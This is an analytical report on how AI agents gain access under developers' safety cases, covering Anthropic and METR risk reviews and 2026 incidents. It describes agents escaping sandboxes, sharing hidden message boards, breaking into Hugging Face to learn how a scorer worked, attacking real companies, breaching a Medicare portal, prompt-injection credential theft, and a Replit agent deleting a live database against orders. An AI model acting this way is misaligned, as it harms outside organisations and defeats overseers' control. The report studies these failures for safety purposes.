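The most detailed outside check is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the version of 3 March 2026. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, but the only change it obtained was to the wording of one minor point. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

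That reassurance comes from customers' deployments, where Anthropic has the fewest monitors. It has some value because so many people were using the model that a dramatic failure would probably have become known. But it covers only the permissions that customers had granted in those first weeks.

METR's main doubts concerned the model's goals and capabilities. It thought Opus 4.6 might recognise when it was being tested, which would make good behaviour in tests less informative, and it was unsure of the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals. It also found little convincing evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do autonomously. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom ultimately thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had first said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers when Anthropic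 followed up.

These doubts affect how much the case depends on customers. A defender of Anthropic can fairly answer worries about permissions by arguing that the model is not inclined to misuse them, since a model not inclined to mislead officials would be safe in a ministry however widely the ministry used it. Anthropic rates this lack of inclination as the only strong factor in the government pathway. However, METR named that pathway as one of three that rely too heavily on the alignment tests, and said that it only "mostly" agreed with the conclusion. If the strong factor deserves less weight, the case depends more on the other two, which are weak monitoring and the belief that governments restrict what they let the model do.

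METR asked Anthropic to restore a claim from the 2025 pilot that Anthropic had left out of the list for Opus 4.6. The pilot's conclusions had depended on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale in a way that might give the model greater opportunities for sabotage than it had at Anthropic. METR considered the omission a significant issue because the argument about other developers would be much weaker if the claim were false. Restoring the claim would at least require Anthropic to reconsider if there were evidence of such use. As the list stood, a competitor could give the model wide permissions and weak supervision, and none of the listed conditions would clearly apply.

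METR had made two more points about access in its first review and withdrew them after Anthropic revised the text. One was that misaligned behaviour could spread among copies of Claude outside the company, and perhaps into the company, while Anthropic's argument covered only its internal safeguards. The other was that Claude could probably look for weaknesses across a much larger area than any one employee, although METR mostly accepted the comparison with a single employee.

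### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, extended the assessment from one model to the whole company. It kept the definition of sabotage, the four claims, the eight pathways and the rating. Anthropic expected to publish these reports every three to six months, which is reasonable for reviewing a model but a long interval for tracking permissions, since customers can change them daily.

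In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that only a small set of outside customers could use. Because there was no general release, Anthropic dropped the pathways based on external use, leaving six. Anthropic rated the risk very low but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic controls and can verify the number of customers, so that number is firmer evidence than a belief about how governments adopt technology. But it doesn't show what each customer allows the model to do, and one customer with a sensitive network may matter more than thousands that use the model for help with emails.

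Within Anthropic, Mythos Preview worked extensively as an autonomous agent and could use computing resources, but it had no permission to manage access controls. Anthropic still concluded that the model had the opportunity to do most of what the pathways require, and that limited affordances alone could not rule out any of them. The company was thus unwilling to rely on restricted access in the setting it knew best, although in February it had counted restricted access as a moderate factor in governments, about which it knew much less.

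The April update also excluded "honest mistakes" from the behaviour it covered, whereas the Opus 4.6 report had included innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations. Excluding them may suit an assessment of misalignment, but a separate part of the safety case would then need to cover them, because an agent with permission to delete records can do the same damage through a misunderstanding as through a hidden goal.

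The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the next full report came out on 14 August 2026 but covered the period only up to 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi (2026), explains that Anthropic thought its individual claims added up to a very low risk, but chose the higher rating because its uncertainty had grown.

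The August report restored the pathways for other developers and governments and put the argument into a more mathematical form. It divides misalignment into what Anthropic already knows about, unknown severe kinds that would appear across a broad range of inputs, and unknown severe kinds that would appear only in particular circumstances. For each of these, the expected harm is

P × H × U,

where P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the harm to expect if it does, and U is the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. The covered risk is the sum of the three results. thezvi accepts this as an accounting identity, but doubts that it helps much when nobody can measure the terms.

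In the formula, a customer's decisions affect H, which depends on what the agent can reach, and U, which depends on whether anyone is watching and able to intervene. In a hypothetical example, one company's agent could do $1 million of damage, and the company's monitoring would prevent 90 per cent of it. A second company gives the same model access to systems where it could do $20 million of damage, and would prevent only 10 per cent. Expected harm is 180 times as high at the second company, even with the same P. P may vary too, since Anthropic now defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a given context, and customers supply much of the context.

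The August argument about outside use is that customers probably use the models in smaller volume and more conservatively than Anthropic does, so the risk is lower. This resembles the February argument about governments and has the same weakness. Customers' average caution does not limit what the least cautious customers can grant, and H is largest for those customers.

thezvi also rejects the claim that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. Once a developer has planned defences against eight pathways, he argues, showing that those eight are under control is poor evidence about the ones it did not think of. He points out as well that models in Anthropic's own evaluations had unintended internet access, which the company discovered only in a later review. If Anthropic could misjudge a model's access in settings that it had arranged itself, its estimates for customers' settings deserve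 still less confidence.

Outside scrutiny of the August report was also limited. In April 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. The change authorised the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request an external review of these reports. According to thezvi, the Trust had not requested one.

### A customer's attempt to use a developer's safety case

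A customer could assess the safety of its own deployment by starting from the developer's argument and adding what it knows about the permissions it has set. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) tries this with an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that share a workspace with people. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 model to write software for the robots. The company requires a very low risk of physical injury and wants losses from faulty code to stay below $10 million.

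Google DeepMind had published an argument that Gemini 2.5 lacked the ability to scheme. Engineers often build a safety case for a whole product partly from cases for its components, such as an aircraft's engine. The RobotCorp team, four people who played the roles of safety experts and decision-makers over 12 weeks, examined whether Google DeepMind's argument could be used this way. They identified significant doubts about its relevance to RobotCorp and found "defeaters" (reasons that would undermine the argument) that they could not resolve.

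The team then changed what a customer controls. They dropped the plan for company-wide use and limited the agent to the product development team. They traced how harm could occur and added ways to detect and prevent it. They also widened the assessment to cover the whole software development process and the robots' working environment. Finally, they changed the chief executive's decision from whether to approve the agent to whether to invest in better controls and more evidence for a possible later approval.

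This was a trial of a method, and the team had little real evidence that the new controls would work. A company with an actual product might also have found ways around the defeaters. Still, the exercise suggests that a customer cannot just adopt a developer's inability argument and add a list of permissions. RobotCorp needed its own control argument, tailored to its code reviews and factory floors. Barrett and colleagues conclude that component safety cases would help customers build these arguments, and that frontier developers do not currently provide such cases.

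Time was also a problem for the claim in RobotCorp's case about taking the agent down if something goes wrong. The team raised three challenges: there may be a delay between detecting a problem and responding, the agent's capabilities may grow during the period the claim is meant to cover, and some of the agent's code may already be in products that RobotCorp has shipped. Revoking the agent's access would stop it from writing more code, but would not remove its existing code from robots working beside people in customers' factories.

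## Agents working inside the companies that build them

AI companies also use their own models, often before any customer can. The developer then sets the agents' permissions itself. Anthropic expects a substantial part of the risk from its models to arise inside the company, because its staff give them powerful affordances early and large amounts of computing power are nearby. If the same is true of its competitors, agents inside a few AI companies may hold the largest share of the access granted so far.

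Anthropic's own descriptions suggest that its agents have a great deal of access. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was using Claude Opus 4.6 in its research, model training, security and deployment safeguards, both with and without human operators. By May, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier. Anthropic thought this access made its developers more productive.

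Anthropic divides the risk of such a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do, which it calls the blast radius. It thinks better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood. But the theoretical blast radius only grows as models become more capable and people give them more access.

The agents also do a large share of the work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers used coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, and that the researchers' use was growing faster than other teams' use.

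Developers can also use models that hardly anyone else has. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage for a general release, although the model was already working extensively as an agent inside the company. By August, Anthropic had a somewhat more capable system, "Model 2", which thezvi says is only for internal use. The most capable models are therefore likely to get wide permissions first inside the companies that build them.

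### What an agent inherits from an employee

Agents often run under the account of the employee who started them, although a company could give each agent its own account with permissions chosen for its task. The employee logs in and starts the agent in a session that has access to everything the employee may use. When the agent runs a command, the company's systems treat the command as the employee's and check it against the employee's permissions.

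At an AI company, those permissions may cover code, internal messages and shared clusters, which are groups of linked computers. They usually let the employee start cloud jobs, programs that keep running on remote machines after the employee closes their laptop. 80,000 Hours says that agents can generally use an employee's normal tools, including those that start cloud jobs. It adds that most people who use agents at technology companies run them in a mode that skips requests for permission. It cites no survey, so "most" may be an impression. But unless AI companies are much stricter than other firms, some of their agents can do everything a research scientist there can.

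Asking the employee to approve each action may help less than hoped. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93 per cent of requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but Anthropic reports that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. Claude Code now has an automatic mode in which a model decides instead. It stops about 83 per cent of overeager actions before they run, and the rest run with whatever permissions the agent has.

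An agent that inherits an employee's permissions can also reach other sources of access, such as credentials stored elsewhere on the employee's laptop. Anthropic tested this in February 2026, when a researcher playing the attacker tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions. The prompt included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed the same instructions. It concluded that the only reliable defence was to keep the credentials out of the agent's reach or block the outgoing message. When staff later shared the prompt on Slack, somebody pointed out that some internal agents could read it there.

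People can also grant agents more access than they realise when they write the restrictions themselves. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. An outsider reported that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents through that address to an attacker's account. Anthropic had treated the list as a set of permitted destinations, but now treats each entry as granting access to every function available at that address.

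Cowork also offers an alternative to letting an agent inherit a user's whole account. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs, and the machine receives a token with narrower permissions for a single session. Anthropic can therefore cut off the agent without locking out the user. When an agent inherits the whole account, stopping it may mean suspending the employee's access too, which could make a manager hesitate. Anthropic has not decided whether agents in general should have their own identity or inherit the user's, and suggests the answer may be a blend.

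Running several agents under one account creates more chances for a mistake, even though it gives the account no new permissions. In a hypothetical case where each session has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error, an employee who runs ten sessions a day would expect one such error in about 1,000 days. At a company with 1,000 such employees, the chance of at least one serious error on any given day is about 63 per cent. An employee could reasonably consider the agent safe from personal experience while the company dealt with serious errors every week.

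### Permissions that need a second person

Some permissions don't pass to an agent in full because no employee has them alone. The most important example is access to model weights, since a stolen copy could run outside the company's control. According to 80,000 Hours, as of May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve such access. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, but it was unclear whether it was in force. 80,000 Hours knew of no such protection at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek, though these companies may have controls they haven't made public.

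A two-person rule for access to the weights makes the argument that a model cannot acquire resources relevant again. An agent that inherits one employee's permissions still lacks the second approval, and would have to get it by persuasion, deception or a break-in. In the restated test, access to the weights moves from G, what people have granted, to A, what the agent could acquire. Tests of whether a model can deceive a colleague or break into an account then help in assessing the risk.

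But the second person has to check the request properly. A busy engineer may quickly approve a plausible request from a trusted colleague's account. If the engineer leaves the checking to another agent, two copies of the same model could provide both approvals.

Outsiders know little about how well such rules work. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists ten controls that Anthropic applies to its weights. Besides the two-person rule, they include limits on how fast data can leave and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version without saying which. It designed this level of protection against criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies, and explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders. An agent with an employee's permissions has an insider's access, though it may lack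 an insider's skill.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines what agents could do with such access at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning text, and shared private information about how staff used and monitored AI. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026 and was not tied to any model's release. METR tentatively plans to repeat it late in 2026.

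METR considered whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

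The evidence on motive came partly from incidents that companies had published or privately reported to METR. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Sometimes they used resources they were not supposed to have. In an example from 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to use a particular language model through an account that turned out to have no credit left, so it searched online for a free model and used that instead. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. But an agent trying only to complete its task may still have a reason to get more computing power when its budget runs out.

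As for opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. It also found that a skilled person could defeat the monitoring, though current models would find this very hard.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. According to 80,000 Hours, an agent could take roughly as much computing power as its user could access. A small deployment might be a single copy of an existing frontier model.

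The initial size of a rogue deployment therefore depends mainly on the employee's permissions. An agent that could not earn any money could still start one on its employer's machines. To keep it going, the agent would need to hide it and plan ahead, which METR found agents do badly. An inability argument therefore gives some reassurance about large and lasting rogue deployments, but very little about small ones. The reassurance about large ones also assumes that the company investigates and makes the shutdown a priority, so a company that noticed nothing would have less protection.

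METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Its findings predate the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in the exercise. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, so a reader can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. Participants could redact or anonymise what they shared, and METR noted redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also depends on good working relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

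METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the published report. METR therefore had more independence than in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report, which Anthropic could have vetoed. But because METR avoided comparisons, its summary doesn't show which of the four companies gives its agents the most access.

### Unlogged agents on a sensitive cluster

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case in which inherited permissions caused damage. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster that held very sensitive resources. Neither Anthropic's logging nor its automated monitoring covered this employee's use of AI. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to start several sub-agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic discovered the agents.

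The agents caused this damage without having to acquire anything. The main agent used the employee's access to the cluster, and the sub-agents then received that access with fewer checks. Each step moved the access further from the person who had been trusted with it.

Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. That is plausible, but the company acknowledges that it can't confirm this because it has no logs. Anthropic's definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes but might cover a deliberate deletion, so the company can't tell which part of its safety case the incident belongs to.

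The harm was also far from catastrophic. Deleting the jobs wasted time and computing power, and somebody noticed they were gone. If a sub-agent had instead quietly copied data from the same cluster, there might have been nothing to notice. A company therefore can't reliably estimate how many incidents have occurred by counting the ones it discovers through their damage.

Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from skipping their checks. At the time of the report, Anthropic's monitoring did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company extended monitoring later in August to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

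### The OpenAI model that posted to GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of a model the company had designed to work on its own for very long periods. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions and submitted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

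OpenAI had placed the model in a sandbox that was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one that let it reach GitHub, and submitted its results. The model acquired this access in the strict sense, since it had to break a restriction to get it. But OpenAI had given it the machine and the hour of unsupervised work that the search required. A less persistent model with the same permissions would have stayed inside the sandbox.

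OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. This leak only helped people train small models faster. If the model had published confidential code, closing the submission would not have undone the leak either.

After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and built a monitor that follows the model's work as a whole and can pause it. Checking each action separately had not been enough, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards.

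Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model found that a computing resource had disappeared and began to explore other machines without a good reason. It connected to machines belonging to the employee it was working for, but failed to get into those of other employees. The employee's permissions probably determined how far the model got, since it was equally persistent in both attempts.

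### Whether customers grant more in total

Developers may give agents powerful access first, but everyone else combined may still end up giving them more. Customers far outnumber developers, and they have things that an AI company generally doesn't, such as patient records, payment systems and factory controls.

The total granted may not be enough to compare the risk from a developer's own agents with the risk from its customers' agents. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, each with an agent that can use $50,000 of computing, and 100,000 customers, each with an agent that can use $5,000. The developer has granted $50 million and the customers $500 million. An agent at the developer that misbehaves on its own can misuse ten times as much as a customer's agent can. But if a shared flaw makes every copy misbehave at once, the customers' copies can together misuse ten times as much as the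 developer's. Customers may therefore matter more for correlated failures, even if none of them grants as much as a developer does.

The customers' $500 million would be spread over 100,000 separate accounts, so the agents would have to coordinate to use it for a single purpose, though not to do harm in many places at once. A developer's computing power, however, is in a few large clusters where its staff already run frontier models.

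Whether developers give agents more access than their customers do depends on the kind of access. A leading developer probably gives its agents more access than any customer does to unreleased models, weights and the systems that train new models. But a single bank could well let an agent move more money than a developer does, and an electricity company may give one control over equipment that no AI developer owns.

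A developer's internal agents can also affect its customers. Opus 4.6 worked on model training and deployment safeguards at Anthropic. If an agent corrupted that work unnoticed, the next model could carry the fault into every company that used it, where it would have whatever permissions those companies had granted. This is a good reason to prioritize the risks of internal deployment, even if customers grant agents more access in total.

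On present evidence, a leading developer probably gives AI agents more access to computing power and AI research systems than any other single organization does. Whether developers grant more access than all their customers combined is unknown, because the necessary figures are missing for both groups. Neither METR's summary nor Anthropic's post on containment states how many agents can change live systems, or how much computing an employee's agent can start without further approval. A count of running agents would not supply either figure. Anthropic also acknowledges that it knows less about how others use its models. In a follow-up letter to the company, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, raised the question of which internal systems a compromised model could reach, and treated it as one that Anthropic had not fully answered.

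## The 2026 incidents in which agents under test reached outside systems

Between April and July 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the systems of several outside organisations. Both companies later described what access their agents had at the start and how far they got. These accounts give enough detail to sort the agents' access into granted, reachable and acquired. They are also relevant to the premise that a model cannot acquire resources, because the agents got most of this access themselves.

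### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model that it did not intend to release. ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company runs such tests without the filters that restrict its public models because it wants to measure everything a model can do. It relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet.

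Inside the sandbox, each agent had a computer with the usual tools for running code. The agent could install software from Artifactory, an internal package store. OpenAI used the store as a safety measure, so that agents could get software without contacting outside sites. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research agents shared one credential for the store.

In May, agents in earlier training runs found that they could also use the store to leave each other messages. The shared credential let them do this without exploiting any weakness. By 26 May some had reached the internet through the store, and a month later others had used the shared credential to obtain an administrator's credential. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy activity had made the store unavailable, OpenAI took it offline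 and revoked the agents' credentials. It also removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the weak points it knew about. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had a new message board and had reached the internet again.

The agents inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts datasets as well as models, might hold material about their test. On 10 July one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The agents combined these logins with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of its live servers, take full control of at least one machine and download four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for its private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging. They went from running code in one place to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

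Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

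Many of the agents on the board had tasks that could not be completed as set. To pass, they had to capture a secret string by exploiting a particular weakness, and some of those weaknesses could not be exploited. The agents soon worked out how to produce the string without the exploit, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to fool. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. A red team listing the reasons a model might seek more access could easily have missed learning how a scorer works.

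METR relied heavily on AI agents to read over a thousand very long transcripts, and a small part of the activity was missing from its data. METR did not check OpenAI's account of the breach. That account has some independent support, because Hugging Face had already detected the theft of two of the credentials that OpenAI later found among the agents' files.

### Six runs at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, in three incidents, in which a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems. Claude's task was to find a piece of secret information on a fictional network. The prompts set no limits on where it could look and told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but its machines were connected because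 of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environments.

Claude Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the six runs. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company's website. When the model had trouble reaching the fictional target, it attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but that never led it to stop.

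Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on a public software registry. It needed an account, which required an email address, and the email providers it first tried required a phone number. The model tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed. It then found a free email provider that let it sign up, opened the registry account and published the package. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it in that time. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get into more of the company's systems.

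In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information and were doing what the exercise asked. This fairly describes how each run began, but it fits less well with Opus 4.7 continuing after it had recognised a real system. Anthropic also acknowledges that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have.

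Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic does not say how many runs had a live connection, so this is not the rate at which Claude attacks real companies when it can. Victims' complaints can't be used to estimate that rate either. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations when it published its account, and neither had noticed anything.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. It had internet access for the task and visited a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent first used the portal normally, then found a way around a block on certain information.

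Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the email that OpenAI later sent to the agency in charge. Without an account or password, the agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

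This agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Critics can attribute the other cases to the models' instructions to hack, but nobody had asked this agent to break into anything. Its task was a research question of the kind that office workers give to agents every day.

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, and notified the agency on 10 September. The agent's access went unreported for 12 weeks. Being able to revoke access was no help during that time, because the people who could have closed the portal did not know about the breach.

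### Sorting the access

| Incident | Granted | Reachable | Acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | A computer in a sandbox; software from the package store | Other agents, through the store; once online, users' exposed credentials | Internet access; control of the store; code on 41 Hugging Face servers; its credentials and private code |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | A test computer and a fictional target | A live internet connection; the real company's website | The company's credentials; several hundred rows of its data |
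| Claude Mythos 5, one run | A test computer and a fictional company's documents | A live internet connection; free email; a public software registry | A registry account; a security company's credentials and further systems |
| Anthropic's research model, one run | A test computer and a fictional target | A live internet connection; credentials on an exposed page | Access to one company's application |
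| Medicare portal | Internet access for research | Public statistics | Internal files and settings; the ability to create a file |

Some of these entries would have belonged in a different column a few days earlier or for a different agent. The 14 Hugging Face logins were publicly visible, but the agents could not reach them until they had broken out of the sandbox and could get online. In the restated test, H (what lies within reach) therefore grows with A (what the agent acquires), so measuring H at the start gives too low a figure for an agent that makes any progress.

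The columns also depend on whether one counts a single agent or the whole group. One agent had to search for the logins, but the others only had to read the message board. An agent running on GPT-5.6 found a Hugging Face credential there and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's store, and used it to make themselves administrators again. Later agents could therefore use access that had taken an earlier agent considerable skill to acquire, without repeating the work.

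METR found that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. A developer that tests agents one at a time could therefore be right that none can acquire some kind of access alone, but wrong about a thousand of them sharing notes. The agents' failures were also far from independent. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began quickly joined it. Clymer and colleagues' formula for the benefit of withdrawing access assumes independent attempts, so it would be unreliable here.

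### What a list of permissions would have missed

If Anthropic had listed its agents' permissions before the tests, the list would have included "no internet access", which was false. The internet connection belongs under "reachable" because nobody had deliberately granted it, but it gave the models as much access as a deliberate grant would have.

OpenAI's list would have been harder to fault, because it would have correctly stated that the agents could install software from an internal store. But METR points out that the minimal permissions needed to install software also let the agents send messages to each other. OpenAI had unknowingly given them a way to communicate, and removing the shared credential in early July did not take it away.

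In the Medicare case, "internet access" would have been a true description of access given deliberately, but a reader could learn very little from it about what an agent can do. An agent on the internet can reach every public website, and how far it gets into each one depends on the site's defences. At an Australian parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, was asked whether one of the company's models could breach water, gas or oil facilities. He replied that OpenAI did not know, because it would depend on each provider's security, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). If he is right, no developer can measure A by testing only its model, because A also depends on the security of other people's systems.

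A list of intended permissions would therefore have undercounted the agents' access in all three cases. A developer can find some of the missing access by testing the permissions, for example by trying to reach an outside address from the agent's machine before the agent starts. Anthropic lists careful checks of every internet path among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. Such a check would have found the open connection in Anthropic's tests, but not the weaknesses in OpenAI's store, which were unknown until the agents discovered them.

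### What remains of "cannot acquire"

The incidents also weaken the acquisition argument's second premise, because these agents acquired credentials, private code and control of other people's machines. OpenAI's agents did so partly by finding previously unknown weaknesses, while Anthropic's models used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Kwon described the Medicare breach as "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

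Failure to earn money was a poor guide to what Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 could acquire. Opus 4.7 earned nothing in the $5,000 test, but it took credentials from a real company in four evaluation runs. Mythos 5 got into a security company's systems even though it could not raise enough money to buy a phone number.

The premise has weakened more for some harms than for others. None of these incidents came near a catastrophe on the scale that safety cases consider. The agents were also running without some of their normal safeguards. Anthropic claims that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did, and OpenAI claims that its production safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Both claims are plausible, but they come from the companies themselves, and METR's investigation did not cover how well safeguards work.

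The limited damage is weak evidence that the agents could not have done more, because they had administrator-level access to a company's live systems and were mainly looking for clues about a scorer. The incidents therefore establish only a minimum for what such agents can acquire. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

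Two of OpenAI's training runs in May suggest that the access an agent is granted still matters, even if capable agents try to break into whatever they need. On 8 May, an agent without internet access had a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. It tried to break out through the package store and failed. On 13 May, an agent in a different run, to which OpenAI had given web access, needed a missing file. It searched the web and used a Hugging Face user's exposed token to look for the file. The tasks differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the agent with web access could try a stranger's credential without first breaking out of its environment.

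The package store was also the agents' main route to the internet in July. If OpenAI had not connected them to it, they would have needed another way out, and some might have found one. OpenAI also supplied the computing power that kept hundreds of agents running for days. Many of those runs ended early on 12 July, including all the central coordinators that METR identified. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply, which METR attributes to the ended runs and a lack of useful findings. The agents had acquired a great deal by then, but most still depended on OpenAI to keep them running long enough to use it.

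Breaking in also leaves traces. OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts over a scan of its network in June, the failure of the store in early July and unusual account activity on 19 July, although people responded slowly to some of these alerts. An agent that starts with a valid login to a live database can read or delete its contents without scanning a network, crashing a server or creating a suspicious account.

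## Coding agents that hold production credentials

Many coding agents start with a login to a production system, the version of a company's software that customers use. Software companies usually also keep at least one development or staging version for trying out changes. An agent that fixes bugs or moves a website to new servers often has access to both, because the developer it works for does. Since 2025, several agents have deleted live data using access they already had or credentials they found in a file, without first having to earn money, persuade anyone or break in.

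### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, whose agent builds and runs applications from a user's descriptions. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The agent nevertheless ran commands that deleted the live database. According to Fortune (2025), this wiped out records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin asked why, the agent wrote that it had panicked after some queries came back empty.

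The agent could do this because, as SaaStr explains, Replit applications then used a single database for both testing and live customer data, so an agent that could change test records could also delete real ones. Replit also had no planning-only mode, so users could not discuss an idea with the agent without giving it the chance to act. Lemkin's freeze seems to have been only an instruction, with no technical lock to enforce it.

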